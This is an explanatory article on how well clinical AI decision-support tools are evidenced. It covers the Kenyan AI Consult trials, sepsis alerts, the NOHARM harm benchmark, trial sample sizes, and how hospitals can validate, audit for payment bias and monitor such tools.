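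Studies of much simpler tools have reported similar figures. The National Early Warning Score adds up points for abnormal pulse, breathing and other signs. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* pooled 11 studies and reported 21% lower odds of death with the score. Eight of the 11 compared death rates before and after the score was introduced, without a control group, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. The reviewers rated the evidence as low certainty.

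Few studies of predictive AI measure its effect on patients. Of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, 38 tested a tool only on past records. Eight assessed patient outcomes, but that count includes studies of diagnostic accuracy, which is not itself a patient outcome.

### Two studies of one tool in Kenya

The best evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the officer fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice.

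*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 in all. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians who rated the visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these officers' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

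Because the physicians judged care from the notes, an officer who wrote fuller notes could have appeared to give better treatment. The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Officers may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write notes that didn't trigger the alert. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits in place of the physicians, its grades showed a 22% drop in treatment errors, so a hospital that lets one AI model grade another may overestimate the benefit.

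Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, which they reported in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but, according to the paper, had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

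| Measure | With AI Consult | Without it | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | No |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | No |
| Feverish patients given an antibiotic | 76% | 79% | No |
| Average spending on antibiotics | $3.71 | $3.85 | Yes, slightly lower |
| Experts' rating of the recorded treatment plan | Odds of a better rating 71% higher | | Yes |

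Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with the tool. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it. Because the result changed direction after adjustment, it is weak evidence of either benefit or harm. The researchers conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

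The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from advice that officers could ignore. Its definition of failure also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are closer to process measures than to outcomes.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers ignored the advice in 23.2% of cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate safety study in 16 Kenyan clinics, where actively harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed 59% of these at least in part, so harmful advice influenced care in about 4.6% of visits. Follow-up found no resulting injuries. Several of the paper's authors work for the company Atman Labs.

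The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, covers only the effect on clinicians' decisions. The finding of no significant difference for patients appears in the line below. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better, but a buyer should ask for evidence that it helps patients before assuming so.

### Alerts for sepsis and pneumonia

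An outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model shows why a hospital can't rely on a developer's own figures. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would have scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic has since revised the model.

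Later sepsis tools have had better results, though not in randomised trials. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on a system in five US hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians may respond faster when the ward is quiet or the case is clear, and those patients might have done better anyway. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study's risk of bias as serious.

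The same review gives a moderate rating to Boussina and colleagues (2024), who found that the death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a different model. The study had no separate control group, so other causes may explain part of the fall.

The most encouraging result comes from a pneumonia tool. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a 2022 trial by Dean and colleagues, in which hospitals switched on the tool at different times. The odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool, and the share of treatment that followed guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%. The trial adjusted for how ill the patients were, but the review still rates its risk of bias as moderate. The tool had a narrow task with clear guidelines, which may be why it did better than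 general advice in primary care.

### Potential harm in written cases

Outcome trials are slow, so researchers also estimate how much harm would result if a physician followed a tool's advice exactly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on 100 questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Omitting an action that all three rated 9, or recommending one that all three rated 1, counts as a potentially severe error.

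A study tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice. These figures come from the study's 2026 revision. News coverage such as PPC Land's used an earlier version, in which the worst of 31 models had a rate of 22.2%.

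More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or referral, which a reviewing physician can easily overlook. But the figures probably overstate the danger in practice, because the software that graded the answers often counted an implied action as missing, and a competent physician would fill in some gaps.

The project also included a randomised study of 101 US physicians, who wrote management plans for these cases. They scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources. But they left out many of its good recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. No part of the project involved treating patients.

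The raters considered only medical harm, so a tool could always recommend the more expensive of two equally good drugs and still get full marks. A hospital therefore needs a separate test of whether payment influences the advice.

### Why so few trials measure outcomes

Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical language models, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data. The arithmetic explains much of this. To detect a change in an outcome from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a trial needs roughly

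patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, known as 80% *power*. For a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0819) ÷ 0.0001 = about 13,500

That is 27,000 patients in total, assuming each patient's result is independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than one patient from each of 90 clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 50% more patients to allow for this. The same allowance would raise the total here to about 40,500. At 90 patients per clinician, the trial would need 450 clinicians, more than four times as many as in Kenya. For rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions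 in primary care, the Kenyan team estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

Testing a process measure requires far fewer patients. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of patients who receive a recommended drug takes about 385 patients per group, so a single hospital can run the test within months.

The effect on patients also shrinks at each step between the advice and the outcome. Suppose a tool could correct a physician's mistake in 500 of 10,000 visits, physicians accept 300 of those corrections, and 30 of the accepted corrections prevent a treatment failure. The tool would then prevent a failure in 0.3% of visits. If 2% of patients would have had a treatment failure without the tool, a trial would need about 32,000 patients per group to detect the difference, before allowing for clustering.

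Language models also change faster than trials can finish. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared 11 months later, when GPT-4o was already old. Many vendors have little reason to pay for such a trial, because their products sell without one and a disappointing result would be hard to explain to customers.

### Testing a tool before and during launch

A single hospital can still learn a lot if it tests a tool in the right order. One such tool is the model that recommends a kidney specialist when a patient's risk of losing kidney function is above 10%.

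The hospital first runs the model in silent mode for a few months. The handbook chapter *Evaluation and Monitoring* suggests checking how many alerts the tool produces, how many are false, and whether it works worse for some groups of patients. Suppose the hospital expected 15 alerts a day based on old records, but the live system produces 40. Staff discover that results from outside laboratories arrive late and that the software treats a missing result as abnormal, which no test on completed records would have shown.

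Someone also has to read the charts to check the tool's output against what was actually wrong with each patient. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies, most of which reported technical scores, while far fewer made this check. The hospital should decide in advance what happens if the silent tool flags someone in immediate danger. A nurse who is not treating the study patients could review the most urgent flags and call the physician if necessary. This slightly compromises the test, but patients' safety has to come first.

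The next step is *local validation*, which compares the model's predictions with results in the hospital's own patients. If 500 people each have a predicted risk of 10%, about 50 of them should lose kidney function. If 100 do, the predicted risk is half the actual rate. The hospital can't wait five years to see who loses kidney function, so it has to check the predictions against outcomes in old records and use silent mode to check that live data reach the model correctly.

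Raising every score may correct the average, but it won't fix a missing test result or a diagnosis that local clinics record differently. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* warns that statistical recalibration alone is not enough. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends comparing a model with a clinically simple alternative. If the latest eGFR result alone would find nearly the same patients, the hospital may not need to buy the model.

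For the launch, *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends a small pilot to check that the alerts reach the right people, and then a study with a comparison group from the same period. If the hospital has 12 clinics, it could use a *stepped-wedge* design, switching the model on in three more clinics each month, in random order. Every clinic eventually gets the model, but in most months some have it and others do not, which helps separate its effect from general trends.

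The order in which clinics get the tool should be random because those that volunteer to go first are often the best run. The internal medicine review raised this concern about a staggered launch in one hospital system, where the early hospitals may have had better technology and emergency teams. The alternative is to randomise individual clinicians, as in the Kenyan trial. This creates more groups to compare, but colleagues in the same clinic share ideas, so the tool can influence clinicians in the control group. A configuration error in the Kenyan trial also briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool.

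Before the launch, the hospital should write down one main outcome, the harms it will look for and when it will analyse them. For the kidney model, the main outcome could be the number of patients who need emergency dialysis without having seen a specialist. The harms should include longer waits for other kidney patients. The hospital should report the department's income alongside these results, so that readers can see whether income was the only thing that improved.

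A hospital too small to detect a change in the main outcome could join with other hospitals or rely on a process measure that earlier trials have linked to better outcomes. A rise in prescriptions for SGLT2 inhibitors among suitable patients is good evidence of benefit because large trials have shown that these drugs protect the kidneys. A rise in referrals is much weaker evidence because nobody knows how many of the visits were useful.

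The hospital also needs a rule for when to switch the tool off. Suppose reviewers judged 5% of recommendations unsafe during silent mode. After launch, pharmacists check 200 random recommendations a month, and the hospital suspends the tool if 20 or more are unsafe. If the true rate is still 5%, the hospital would suspend the tool by chance in fewer than one month in 300. If the rate doubles to 10%, the hospital has about a 50% chance of suspending the tool in the first month and a 90% chance within three.

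Three months is a long time to leave a dangerous tool running. With a lower limit, dangerous tools would be suspended sooner, but so would more good ones. A single serious injury should therefore trigger an immediate review, whatever the monthly count, and the tool should shut off automatically if it loses access to data it needs. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an independent safety board reviewed the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The trial had no formal rules for stopping early if the tool proved effective.

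### An audit for payment influence

To test whether payment influences the tool's advice, the hospital can give it the same patient case twice, changing only the insurer, the price or the sponsor. The hospital can run this basic test in silent mode, before the tool affects anyone, and again after every update.

| What the auditor changes | Acceptable reason for different advice | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
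| Insurer | A published coverage rule, which the tool mentions | The tool gives a different medical reason |
| Price | The patient would struggle to pay, and a cheaper drug is about as good | The tool describes the expensive drug as less effective |
| Sponsor | None | Any consistent change |

The NOHARM project used a similar method for other purposes. Physicians chose ten changes to each case that should not have affected the advice, such as adding an irrelevant detail to the patient's history. All the models did worse on the changed versions. An auditor should therefore expect some answers to change even if money has no influence, and look for changes in one direction.

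Suppose a physician invents 200 patients with possible heart failure and asks the tool whether each needs an echocardiogram. She enters each patient once with insurer A, which pays fee-for-service, and once with insurer B, which pays by capitation.

| | Insurer B: scan | Insurer B: no scan |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer A: scan | 70 | 30 |
| Insurer A: no scan | 10 | 90 |

The tool assesses the same 200 patients under two insurers. It recommends a scan for 100 of them under insurer A, which pays for the scan, and 80 under insurer B, which does not. The 160 patients who get the same advice both times provide no information about the insurer's effect. Of the 40 whose advice changes, 30 are recommended a scan only under insurer A and 10 only under insurer B. If the insurer made no difference, the split should be close to 20 and 20, and a split at least as uneven as 30 and 10 would occur by chance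 in only about one in 450 tests.

As a check, the auditor also enters each patient twice with the same insurer. The advice changes for 24 of them, 13 in one direction and 11 in the other. Random variation can therefore explain many of the changes in the main test, but not their direction.

She then reads all 40 pairs, because the two insurers may have different coverage rules. Insurer B might require a blood test before it pays for a scan, or cover scans only at another hospital. Suppose published rules like these explain nine of the 30 changes and one of the ten. That leaves 21 and 9, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The evidence is now much weaker, so she should repeat the test with more patients before accusing anyone.

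The system should show even a legitimate coverage rule separately from its medical advice, as it should any other cost consideration, so that the physician knows there is something to appeal.

Paired tests can miss a tool that favours profitable patients without reading the insurer's name. This can happen, for example, if the hospital switches the tool on only in clinics where most patients have one kind of insurance. To catch this, the auditor still has to compare similar real patients with different insurance, though these patients may also differ in ways that the records don't show.

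The auditor can also use the change log to check whether changes to the tool's settings cluster after new insurance contracts. Suppose the hospital signed four contracts in two years and changed the settings 12 times. The 30 days after each signing cover 16% of the period, so about two of the 12 changes should fall within them. If the changes were timed at random, five or more would fall within them only about 3% of the time. But a new contract may bring new patients or new software, either of which could justify a change, so the auditor should also check whether each change raised or lowered the hospital's income under the new contract.

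She can also check whether the tool's mistakes are mostly unnecessary scans or missed ones. In a review of 60 wrong recommendations for insurer A's patients, she might find 45 unnecessary scans and 15 missed ones. Medical caution could explain this, since missing heart failure is usually worse than doing an extra scan. But the same caution should apply to insurer B's patients. If 60 errors there include 20 unnecessary scans and 40 missed ones, the mistakes favour the hospital's income in both groups, which caution can't explain.

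### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passes all these tests can still get worse as patients change, laboratories adopt new methods, physicians write notes differently, and vendors release updates. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after launch. Most of those that did had no continuous check for *drift*, a gradual decline in performance as conditions change. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse.

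Accuracy is also harder to measure once a tool is in use, because a successful tool helps prevent the events it predicts. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating. Without treatment, 100 of them would deteriorate, but physicians act on the alerts and only 60 patients do. The model now seems to overestimate the risk, although it correctly predicted what would happen without treatment. If the vendor lowers the scores to match, the tool will flag fewer patients, and some will miss treatment that would have protected them. The hospital should record what physicians did after each alert before it lets anyone adjust the model.

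Statistics won't reveal every problem. A nurse may notice that a tool keeps recommending a drug the pharmacy no longer stocks, long before the tool's accuracy figures change. Yet hospitals seem to consult clinicians much less after launch than before it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved physicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal system for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil does not name the review, so its methods are difficult to check, and some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't report.

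Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating data-driven CDS, and none suggested involving health professionals in monitoring a product after it reaches the market. A hospital will probably have to design its own system for this. It could give one clinician in each department a few paid hours a month to read a random sample of the tool's advice, collect colleagues' complaints and report to the CDS committee. The same clinician could also have the authority to switch the tool off in an emergency.
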